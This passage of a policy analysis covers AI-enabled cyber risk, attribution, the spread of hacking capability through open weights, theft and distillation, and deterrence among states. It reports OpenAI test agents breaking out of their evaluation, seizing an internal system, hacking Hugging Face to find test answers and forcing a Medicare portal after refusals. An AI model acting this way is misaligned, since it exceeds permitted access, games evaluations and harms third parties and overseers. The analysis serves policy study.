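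OpenAI's technical report explains how the two companies made the connection. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to examine files that its agents had stored with an outside service. The files included login credentials for Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found that storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

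The FBI might have traced the server name to OpenAI without the company's help. But the name alone would not have shown whether OpenAI was the source of the attack or another victim, since an intruder could have hijacked the server or planted its name. OpenAI's records of the test its agents were taking resolved that question.

Nobody in the Australian government noticed when an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the country's health insurance system, Medicare. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the portal had refused some of the agent's requests before the agent found a way in. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published advice about the Hugging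 Face case, which also involved an OpenAI agent, without knowing about the Services Australia break-in five weeks earlier.

OpenAI reported the intrusion on 10 September by emailing a public inbox for security tips. Services Australia's staff found the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

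In all three cases, an American company identified the culprit from its own records and chose to report it. Companies do not always volunteer this information. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that the company confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it. A hostile government running the same kind of agent would not notify the victim.

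### A crisis without a culprit

RAND has tested how American officials might respond to a much larger attack before they know who is responsible. Predd and colleagues ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, starting in spring 2025, with a total of 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts. In the scenario, participants advised the president after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

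In the first turn, the participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had carried out the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work quickly with China to secure networks and stop the agent from spreading. A government can hardly mobilize against China while cooperating closely with it, so a wrong guess could do great damage even if the government later corrected it.

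Participants leaned towards more aggressive responses because they did not know whether more attacks would follow. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better defences for critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures would give officials time to investigate. Participants wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly and find out who owned it and whether the attack was an accident. They also wanted it to set up a private channel to China before any such crisis.

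The exercise is more convincing on why attribution matters than on whether it is possible, because the organizers gave the players the correct answer after a week and the players could rely on it. In the Medicare case, the victim heard nothing for almost three months, and a hostile operator would have tried to make the evidence misleading.

### When nobody gave the order

Investigators usually assume a motive when they attribute an attack, and ask who would want the victim's secrets. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might have the answers to a test. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. An analyst who suspected a rival of Hugging Face, or a government interested in its data, would have been wrong.

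After investigators identify the operator, they must still decide what it is responsible for. OpenAI did not order either break-in, but it built the agents, removed some of their safeguards for testing, and was in the best position to stop them. It also had warnings. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and decided not to stop it. Agents had taken control of an internal system the day before, but OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July, when it took the system offline and began repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through another flaw. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signs. This looks like carelessness rather than aggression, but it can still justify a penalty.

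Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the Medicare case raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. A government task force was to consider this and whether the law was adequate, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Criminal laws often depend on intent, which makes them awkward to apply when an AI agent chose the method on its own. Governments could instead hold operators liable for damage regardless of intent.

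The question is harder between states. International law generally holds a state responsible for what its agencies do and for private acts it directs or controls. By that standard, the United States did not attack Australia. Australia could still argue that a state must take reasonable care to prevent dangerous activity on its territory, but governments disagree about how far this duty applies to cyberspace.

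Punishment cannot deter an attack that nobody decides to make, but it can give companies a reason to take precautions. It can also discourage them from reporting an attack. Suppose a company finds that its agents have broken into a foreign network. It expects a fine of 50 if someone else discovers the break-in and 15 if it reports it. If the chance of discovery is 20%, staying silent costs 10 on average, so the company stays silent. The government could make reporting less expensive than silence by cutting the fine for prompt disclosure below 10 or raising the fine for concealment above 75. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026).

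A government that ordered an attack could also claim over a hotline that it was an accident. To disprove this, investigators would need complete records of the agent's instructions and of what its operators did when they learned of the attack. They may not get that much access. For the independent review of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That excluded the earlier warnings, which matter most for deciding whether the company was careless. Rival governments would want to choose the reviewers and the dates they examine.

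### Sabotage that looks like a fault

A victim may not realize that it has been attacked. For more than a year, Iranian officials blamed the damage that the Stuxnet worm was doing to their centrifuges on faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. European security researchers eventually found the worm because it had spread to computers around the world. Outsiders might never discover sabotage confined to one AI company's network.

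An AI training run can fail because of a bad chip, a programming mistake or an intruder. Suppose an unusual kind of failure appears in 90% of sabotaged runs and 20% of the others. In quiet times, a government might put the chance of sabotage at 5% before seeing the failure. Afterwards the chance would be about 19%, and the sensible response would be to have engineers investigate. In a crisis, the same government might start at 50%, and the same failure would raise this to about 82%. That would pass the earlier 70% threshold for retaliation, even though the government had no more evidence about the failure than it would have had in quiet times.

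MAIM could therefore cause false accusations even when nobody has sabotaged anything. If states openly threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, each will be quicker to suspect sabotage when a training run goes wrong. Engineers can repeat the run on different hardware to help rule out a bad chip, but the problem could reappear whether it came from a programming mistake or a flaw planted by an intruder. To tell those two apart, they would have to find out how the flaw got into the code, which may take longer than a government in a crisis is willing to wait.

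## How AI capability spreads and what slows it

After an attack, investigators have to suspect everyone with an AI capable of it. That group is growing much faster than the group that can build one. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that leading companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. Running a finished model costs much less. Anyone can rent one for a few dollars a task, and someone who downloads one needs only enough hardware for the copies they want to run.

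Catching up also takes less compute than leading. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch AI's index of general AI ability. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 148 after training with about an eleventh of the compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

### What is spreading

Researchers have measured hacking ability more thoroughly than most other dangerous skills. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them without human help. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to break into completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in performance AISI had seen. GPT-5.5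 was the second model to complete one of these attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The simulated networks have no staff fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first time it has given a model that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but it had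 a commercial reason to avoid the rating, which led to delays in parts of Astra's development and release and to restrictions on the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

### Six routes

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Users can remove the safeguards and run the model without being monitored. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open-weight models. Developers may also release abilities they did not plan to create. The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but the model also more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of this risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but they were public by October.

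Theft has the same effect as open release, except that at first only the thief has a copy. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about insiders as well as hackers, including employees who believe AI should be free and researchers whom a foreign government pressures when they visit home. They suggest that companies could deter theft by announcing that they have hidden weaknesses in their models' weights. Even if the announcement was a bluff, a thief could not be sure that the stolen model was safe to use, though paying customers might have the same worry about the model they were buying.

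A developer can also train a new model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. The new model gains much of the better model's skill, and the developer doesn't need access to the better model's weights. This may work less well for skills that the better model refuses to demonstrate. AISI and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 beat an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, but scored far below the leading American models, which averaged 76%. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain the gap. If so, a commercial model that refuses to help with attacks also slows the spread of hacking skill to models trained on its answers. But GLM-5.3 got much of its skill from Z.ai's own training, so a developer with enough compute can develop the missing skill itself.

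Attackers can also use the commercial model directly, as the group behind the GTG-1002 espionage did with Claude. OpenAI reports that in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Refusals therefore work best when the company also notices repeated attempts and closes the account. OpenAI monitors for misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

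Smuggled chips mainly help people who want to train models or run very many copies. A buyer in a permitted country can buy chips legally and then send them to a country that is barred from having them. Training a frontier model with smuggled chips would take tens of thousands of them, while a small group running a single downloaded model would need only a few, which it could probably rent or buy openly.

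Falling prices help AI capability spread. At the developers' advertised prices, one long AISI test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both Chinese open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

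Low prices let an attacker make up for a weaker model by trying more often. The testing company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the goals at $17 to $46 an attempt, while a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73% at $2 to $3, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a WIRED report. If a model succeeds 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. But the attempts may not be independent. In AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model up to step 11 and then stalled, and more attempts help little if a model always gets stuck in the same place.

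### How far behind open models are

The time open-weight models take to match the best closed model gives a rough idea of how long restrictions on a new capability can last.

| Published | What was compared | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
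| July 2026 | Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| October 2026 | Hacking ability (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the source of its July results, also says the lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This suggests that open models are catching up. The newest figure, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, does not continue the trend, but it uses a different measure from AISI's, so comparing the two cannot show whether the gap has started to widen again. The lag also appears longer on complete attacks than on short tasks, though AISI trusts its results on complete attacks less because it has only a few simulated networks.

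A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the frontier jumps. If Barry's lag is measured back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, the model was about as good as the best closed models at the start of 2026, before the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its lag estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. If they stay four to seven months behind, an open model as good at hacking as Astra would appear between January and April 2027.

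### What the lag gives defenders

Suppose a security team with the best closed model finds a flaw today and reports it to the software's developer. By convention, the developer gets up to 90 days to fix the flaw before the team publishes it, as The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* explains. If open models are four months behind, attackers can find the same flaw after about 120 days, which leaves users 30 days to install the fix. If the lag is seven months, users have 120 days.

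Whether this is enough depends on how quickly they install the fix. In this invented example, half of the remaining computers get it each period.

| Half the remaining computers get the fix every | Still exposed after a four-month lag | Still exposed after a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 5% | Almost none |
| Month | 50% | 6% |
| Year | 94% | 80% |

The extra three months make a big difference to office computers and hardly any to machinery that its owners update once a year or less.

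Even these figures are too optimistic, because they assume that attackers have to discover the flaw themselves, when a published fix shows them where to look. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model worked out how to attack 8 of the flaws. It did the same for 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows. The slowest of the Windows attacks took 5.7 hours to develop, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Access to Mythos Preview is restricted, but Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight GLM-5.3 built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Digital Today reports two recent cases in which real attackers used a flaw soon after its disclosure, one within 20 hours and the other within 10.

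For such flaws, the danger begins on day 90, when the developer publishes the fix and nobody has installed it yet. The lag therefore gives defenders time to find flaws and write fixes, but no extra time to install them. Installation can be slow because companies often have to test a fix to make sure it doesn't crash their systems, and many fixes require them to switch something off.

Early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview seems to help companies find more software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to 13 large American companies. According to a study summary reproduced by Mediafax, they then disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology companies. The gain fell to about 40% when the researchers compared them with 26 large non-Chinese companies instead. Anthropic's choice of the 13 companies may also have affected the result, and disclosed flaws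 may remain unfixed on some computers.

### Three controls and what they miss

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to threaten rival states with sabotage and also to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. They doubt that threats will reliably restrain such groups, so they propose three controls to limit what the groups can do.

Chip security means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smuggling. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer and any planned resale, and inspectors would visit to check that the chips were still where they should be. Chips could also require regular authorisation to keep working, so stolen ones would eventually shut down. The licence and inspection records could also help states verify a treaty.

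Weight security means protecting finished models and research secrets from theft. Developers would give access only to employees who need it, and governments would help them vet staff and warn them about hackers' methods. The aim is to stop terrorists and rogue insiders, not the most capable states, because keeping those states out could take years and drive away foreign researchers.

Securing deployed models means preventing customers from misusing them. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, and would also filter inputs and outputs and check customers' identities. A virologist with a legitimate need could then get answers that an anonymous user could not. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be partly liable for serious harm.

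| Route | Control that applies | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | None of the three once the weights are public | Anyone can use and alter the model |
| Stolen weights | Security of weights | Theft by a great power |
| Distillation | Security of deployed models, in part | Harmless-looking questions from many accounts |
| Misuse of commercial access | Security of deployed models | New ways around the safeguards, false identities |
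| Smuggled chips | Security of chips | Chips already in the wrong hands, consumer hardware |
| Falling prices | None | The same skill costs less each year |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare their safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Three independent safeguards that each stop 90% of attempts would together let only 0.1% through. This layering works well within one route, such as commercial access, but an attacker needs only one open route. If there are four routes and each independently has a 90% chance of being closed, the chance that at least one is open is about 34%. Identity checks on a commercial model don't stop someone who has stolen its weights or who can download an equally good model for free.

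Open-weight release is therefore the biggest gap. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement not to publish models above certain thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist. A country that did not join could still publish such a model, and a single release would make the skill available to everyone. Current American policy does not close the gap either. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed frontier models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the scheme does not cover open ones.

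The three controls can still delay the spread of AI capability. Hendrycks and colleagues do not present them as a permanent solution, and they want governments to use the delay to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds a competitive reason to prepare, which is that countries that cope well with accidents and misuse may gain more from AI over time than the country that developed it first.

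### How far the uranium comparison holds

Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are scarce and easy to track, and the amount matters. More uranium can make a bigger explosion, and the compute used to train a model predicts its test scores very closely. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure nuclear material in Russia because neither country wanted terrorists to get it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China could cooperate on chips for the same reason.

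The comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest for building AI. A state that cannot get enough chips will struggle to train a frontier model, just as a state without enriched uranium or plutonium cannot build a bomb. The comparison is much weaker for using AI, because weights are easy to copy and a model trained on 100,000 chips can run on a few. A company that recovers a stolen hard drive cannot know how many copies the thief made, whereas guards who secure a stock of uranium can be reasonably sure that nobody else has it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare releasing dangerous biological knowledge to publishing a cookbook that nobody can withdraw, and that comparison fits weights better.

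Chips still limit how much someone can do with a copied model. An armed group with eight chips might run a few agents, while a state with thousands could attack many targets at once. Chip controls may therefore keep attacks small even when they cannot stop small groups from getting the capability. Falling chip prices will weaken this limit.

### Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders

People who want AI to spread freely say that defenders will use it too. This argument is most convincing for software that is updated often. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that better models and better ways of using them greatly improved the search for bugs within a few months. A flaw that Mozilla fixes is gone for good once users update. Defenders also have an advantage if their models are better than the attackers', because they can find and fix most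 of the flaws that the attackers' models would find before attackers can use them.

Wide access matters here because some defenders are not large companies with special permission. Hugging Face, for example, had to fall back on an open-weight model to investigate its break-in. Its chief, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities".

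Recent events have made some supporters of open models less certain. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October, which people have called "Black October". He thinks it marks when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. But the disclosures can also mean that defenders are finding flaws before criminals do, and Lambert sees reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working.

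Power grids, water systems and hospitals are in a worse position because some of their software goes without fixes for years or even decades, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. The machines may have to run without interruption or need an old version of the software to work with other equipment, and sometimes the company that wrote it no longer exists. An attacker needs to find only one of the remaining flaws. Papadatos similarly says that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

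AI could eventually remove some of these obstacles. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a future in which organizations use AI agents to fix software they bought, without waiting for the seller. This would help most when the seller has gone out of business, but it would not help a power station that cannot shut down to install the fix. For at least the next few years, wide access to AI will probably help those attacking infrastructure more than those defending it, and the owners' best protection will be to keep critical machines off the internet and be able to run them by hand.

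Biology favours the attacker for a different reason, which is that defenders have no equivalent of a software update. A vaccine or drug can take years to develop, and many viruses still have no cure. Pathogens also copy themselves, so a small release can grow while researchers look for a treatment. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models were already better than experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry and at solving problems in laboratory work. These results show how good the advice is, but not whether a beginner could carry it out, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. This uncertainty is a reason for more caution than with software, because misjudging a biological model could lead to an epidemic, whereas the damage from misjudging a hacking model can often be repaired. Some of the best defences work regardless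 of who has the AI, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, which an attacker might need however good the advice was.

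## Small and middle-sized states with strategic AI

Few governments will ever train a frontier model. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, private investment in American AI approached $286 billion in 2025, and no coalition of middle powers could match the leaders' spending. But a smaller state can strengthen its hackers with a rented commercial model or a downloaded open-weight one, build cheap drones that partly steer themselves, or control a supply that the leaders need. Any of these can give it some power over a much stronger country.

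### Why a small state would want strategic AI

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz listed seven reasons why states want the bomb and expected four of them to explain most new cases. A state may doubt that its great-power ally would fight for it, face an enemy that already has the bomb, fear an enemy's stronger army, or find nuclear weapons cheaper than a conventional arms race. All four also apply to AI. A country with a powerful neighbour may hope that drones and cyberattacks would do enough damage to deter an invasion, even without an ally's help.

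Waltz thought prestige was a weaker motive for acquiring nuclear weapons, though a small state may want its own AI industry partly to join in when larger states negotiate the rules. He considered attack an unlikely motive, because anyone who used a nuclear weapon would have to fear retaliation. Attack is a more likely motive with AI, because a government can use it to steal money or secrets without starting a war. Unlike a nuclear weapon, AI can also earn money legally.

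### North Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands

North Korea is poor, isolated and under heavy sanctions, and it uses AI to get money. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used its Claude models to win remote programming jobs at large American technology companies. They used Claude to invent careers, pass technical interviews and do the work, although some could barely program or write professional English. Their wages helped fund the North Korean government. The operatives needed only access to a commercial service under false names, not advanced chips.

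Punishment is unlikely to deter this kind of fraud. New sanctions would add little to those already in place, and nobody will attack a nuclear-armed country over stolen wages. Denial is more promising, since AI companies can close accounts and employers can vet new hires more carefully. The fraud may help pay for weapons, but it does not change the balance of power by itself.

Ukraine has used drones against Russia, the nuclear power that invaded it. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks near Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. People flew the drones remotely, and the security service said AI software took over when a drone lost its signal. The targets included bombers that Russia uses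 against Ukrainian cities and counts among its nuclear forces.

Russia's published policy allows it to use nuclear weapons if an attack would disrupt its ability to retaliate, but it responded to the raid with conventional missiles and drones. Most of its nuclear warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, so the raid did not threaten its ability to retaliate. A small state with better autonomous weapons could come closer to threatening it without knowing how close it was. The raid also did not persuade Russia to end the war. Cheap drones have helped Ukraine resist an invasion, but that is only weak evidence that they could have deterred one.

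The Netherlands has no frontier model, but chipmakers everywhere depend on ASML's lithography machines. Chatham House recommends this kind of specialization to middle powers, because a country that dominates one part of the AI supply chain gains leverage over everyone who depends on that part. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 it began restricting some older ones. It acted after heavy American lobbying, and ASML relies on American components that Washington could withhold. The Dutch have great leverage over China's chip industry, but so far they have used it largely as the United States wanted.

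States that offer energy and capital also depend on Washington. The United Arab Emirates has used both to attract American data centres, but it needs American export licences for the chips. Hosting the data centres also gave Iran targets in March 2026.

### Whether more holders would mean more caution

Waltz argued that the world should welcome the gradual spread of nuclear weapons more than fear it. Leaders often start conventional wars because they misjudge who will win and expect to survive a defeat. Nuclear weapons make the likely damage much easier to foresee, since every warhead that gets through can destroy a city. Even a small arsenal would be enough to deter an attacker, who only has to believe that some warheads would survive. Waltz suggested that a new nuclear state might deploy ten real warheads and ten dummies. He also argued that leaders of poorer countries would not be reckless,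 noting that Muammar Gaddafi of Libya and Idi Amin of Uganda both became cautious when foreign retaliation threatened their hold on power.

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, answered Waltz in a later book they wrote together, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Sagan agreed that deterrence could work if states met three requirements. The first state to get the bomb must not attack a rival that is still building one, both must have forces that can survive an attack, and neither may use a weapon by accident or without authority. But he doubted that armed forces would reliably meet these requirements. Large organizations follow routines, look for information in familiar places and contain competing groups. Officers also tend to favour preventive war, partly because they train for decisive attacks and leave the political consequences to others.

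Sagan tested his theory on the United States because its armed forces are highly professional and under firm civilian control, so any problems there should be worse elsewhere. During the Cuban missile crisis, staff at a base in Montana gave themselves the ability to launch missiles on their own. He expected new nuclear states to have more trouble, especially where officers run the government or win promotion through loyalty to the leader.

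Waltz's argument relied on nuclear weapons spreading slowly. He counted seven nuclear states after 35 years and thought the slow pace fortunate, because rapid changes can unsettle relations between states. AI spreads to far more actors, and by several routes at once. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) also points out that a country either has the bomb or does not, whereas dangerous AI capabilities spread by degrees. Rivals also can't easily tell how much capability a country has. Models and code are so easy to copy that, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), they are a poor measure of what an organization can do.

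Copying does help with one of Waltz's conditions, survival, because a small state can hide copies of a model's weights more easily than it can hide warheads. But a hidden copy deters an attacker only if its owner can still do unacceptable damage with it. The owner needs working computers and a way into the enemy's systems, and the enemy may have closed that way in since the owner found it.

Deniability also weakens Waltz's argument that anonymous nuclear attacks are unlikely because no attacker could be sure of staying anonymous. He added that a nuclear-armed Libya would have to be especially careful, since the victim of someone else's anonymous attack might blame Libya and retaliate. That reasoning works when only a few countries are suspects. If a hundred governments and any number of criminals can run the same model, a government that has it attracts no particular suspicion and so has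 no extra reason for caution.

The biggest difference from nuclear weapons is what the holder risks. A cyberattack that closes a port for a week does not threaten anyone with annihilation. Its effects are uncertain and its user expects to survive any response, and Waltz himself expected leaders to take chances under those conditions. Even nuclear-armed neighbours take chances when the fighting seems likely to stay small. India and Pakistan fought over Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons.

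Sagan's argument applies better to AI. A government uses hacking tools every day, so it has many more chances to make a mistake than with a missile in a silo, and it cannot recover a model that a careless agency has leaked. Sagan chose the United States as a hard test of his argument. OpenAI is a similar test, because it has more money and expertise than most governments but still failed to contain its agents during the Hugging Face attack. Sagan's remedy is less useful for AI. He wanted nuclear states to keep small arsenals, with civilian organizations in charge and the warheads stored away from the missiles, but a hacking model is useful only when it is connected to a network.

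Sagan, however, feared accidents that could destroy a city, whereas the damage from AI incidents has so far mostly been repairable. The spread of AI will therefore probably cause many more incidents than the spread of nuclear weapons has, most of them much less deadly. Waltz still has a point about states when an attack could kill millions, since any government that launched one would risk its own destruction.

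A small state would be in most danger if it tried to build frontier AI itself. It would have a large, visible data centre and probably no nuclear weapons to protect it, so a stronger country would risk much less by bombing it than by bombing an American or Chinese one. A state that downloads a model avoids this danger because it has no comparable target. Waltz noted that Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor made Arab governments more determined to get nuclear weapons and likely to be more secretive about it. Bombing a data centre might have a similar effect.

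### Ten states instead of two

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair, because Sagan needs to be right only once while Waltz has to be right every time. The more states there are, the harder it is for Waltz to be right every time. Among n states there are

n × (n − 1) / 2

pairs, so two states form one pair and ten form 45. If every pair had an independent 1% chance of a serious crisis each year, the chance of at least one crisis would be 1% with two states and about 36% with ten. This exaggerates the danger, since most pairs of countries have no serious quarrel. If only five of the 45 pairs were hostile, the figure would be about 5%. But even a few rivalries can affect one another. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, warns that a world of several regional nuclear rivalries may be harder to manage than the Cold War was.

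Numbers matter even more under MAIM, where any rival may sabotage a project that it considers threatening. If each of n outside states has an independent probability p of sabotaging the project, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 5%, this is about 10% for two states and 40% for ten. More potential saboteurs make it riskier to start a project, which is what MAIM's supporters want. But the added risk is modest compared with the prize. In the earlier example, only a chance of failure above 95% deterred a government. It would take 59 such states to reach that level, even if every act of sabotage succeeded.

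The same states might also sabotage a harmless project by mistake. Suppose each has a 5% chance of doing so and a 15% chance of sabotaging a real bid for dominance.

| Outside states | Pairs among them | Chance that a harmless project suffers sabotage | Chance that a bid for dominance does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 28% |
| 10 | 45 | 40% | 80% |
| 20 | 190 | 64% | 96% |

A government has reason to hold back only if doing so makes sabotage less likely. The difference in sabotage risk between the two kinds of project grows from 18 percentage points with two states to 40 with ten, then falls to 32 with twenty. With enough states, at least one will probably attack whatever the government does, so restraint adds little safety. The government would also have trouble knowing whom to reassure or negotiate with, because any of twenty states might be responsible for an attack.

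These figures assume that each state decides independently, which is unlikely because governments share intelligence, watch the same news and copy each other. Suppose each state's chance of sabotage is 2% in nine years out of ten and 32% in a crisis year, which still averages 5%. With ten states, the chance that at least one acts is then 18% in a normal year and 98% in a crisis year, or about 26% overall. That is lower than the 40% for independent decisions, but the danger is concentrated in crisis years, when a mistake is most likely to lead to war and about three states would act in the same year on average.

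States may also leave sabotage to others, because a saboteur risks retaliation while everyone who fears the project benefits. If each of ten states therefore cut its own chance of sabotaging the project to 1%, the combined chance would be about 10%, no higher than with two states at 5%. States also differ greatly in ability, and many could not get into a well-guarded project at all, so the number of worried governments is a poor measure of the danger to the project.

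### Deterring a great power together

Smaller states have long tried to make up for weakness by forming alliances, but Waltz did not think this worked for nuclear weapons. He wrote that "nuclear forces do not add up" because technology matters more than the number of warheads, and because no government would let its partners decide to use weapons when doing so might be suicidal for every member of the alliance.

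The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy is meant to extend MAIM to many states. A new international organization would move most frontier compute to a few secure sites, supervise AI development there, and cut off members that broke the rules. Members could also switch off a dangerous project if enough of them, perhaps 30%, voted to. In extreme cases, any state able to attack a site could do so alone. European countries would start the coalition and announce, in deliberately vague terms, what might provoke them. Britain and France would strengthen their nuclear forces so nobody could coerce them.

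The voting rule keeps the risk of a wrongful shutdown low even when there are many members. Suppose each of ten members has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a harmless project is dangerous. If any member could shut the project down, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 40%. If a shutdown takes three votes, the chance is about 1%. A dangerous project would still get at least three votes about 95% of the time if each member had an independent 50% chance of recognizing the danger. The rule works less well if the members rely on the same intelligence, or on the same AI model to interpret it, since they would then make the same mistakes.

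The plan undoes part of this benefit by letting states attack on their own. This power is meant as a safeguard in case someone takes control of the organization, but it also lets the most frightened member act when the others disagree. The vote depends on the United States and China first giving up control of most of their compute. The coalition is trying to make them do this, and until they do, it can rely only on its members' threats.

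Threats such as a French attack on an American data centre are hard to believe. The strategy's defenders point out that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without suffering nuclear retaliation. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, whereas France would be turning an ally into an enemy. The defenders reply that France would try many milder steps first, and that the alliance would already have collapsed by the time France attacked. This makes an attack somewhat more plausible, but American leaders would probably still expect France to back down first.

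Economic pressure is more believable. Under another proposal, middle powers would impose export controls, sanctions and finally full economic isolation on countries that pursue superintelligence. All members would act at the same time to spread the effects of any retaliation among them. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have less than half the population needed, so the coalition would probably have to include India or a large number of developing countries. The United States could also offer members exemptions, one by one, in return for leaving.

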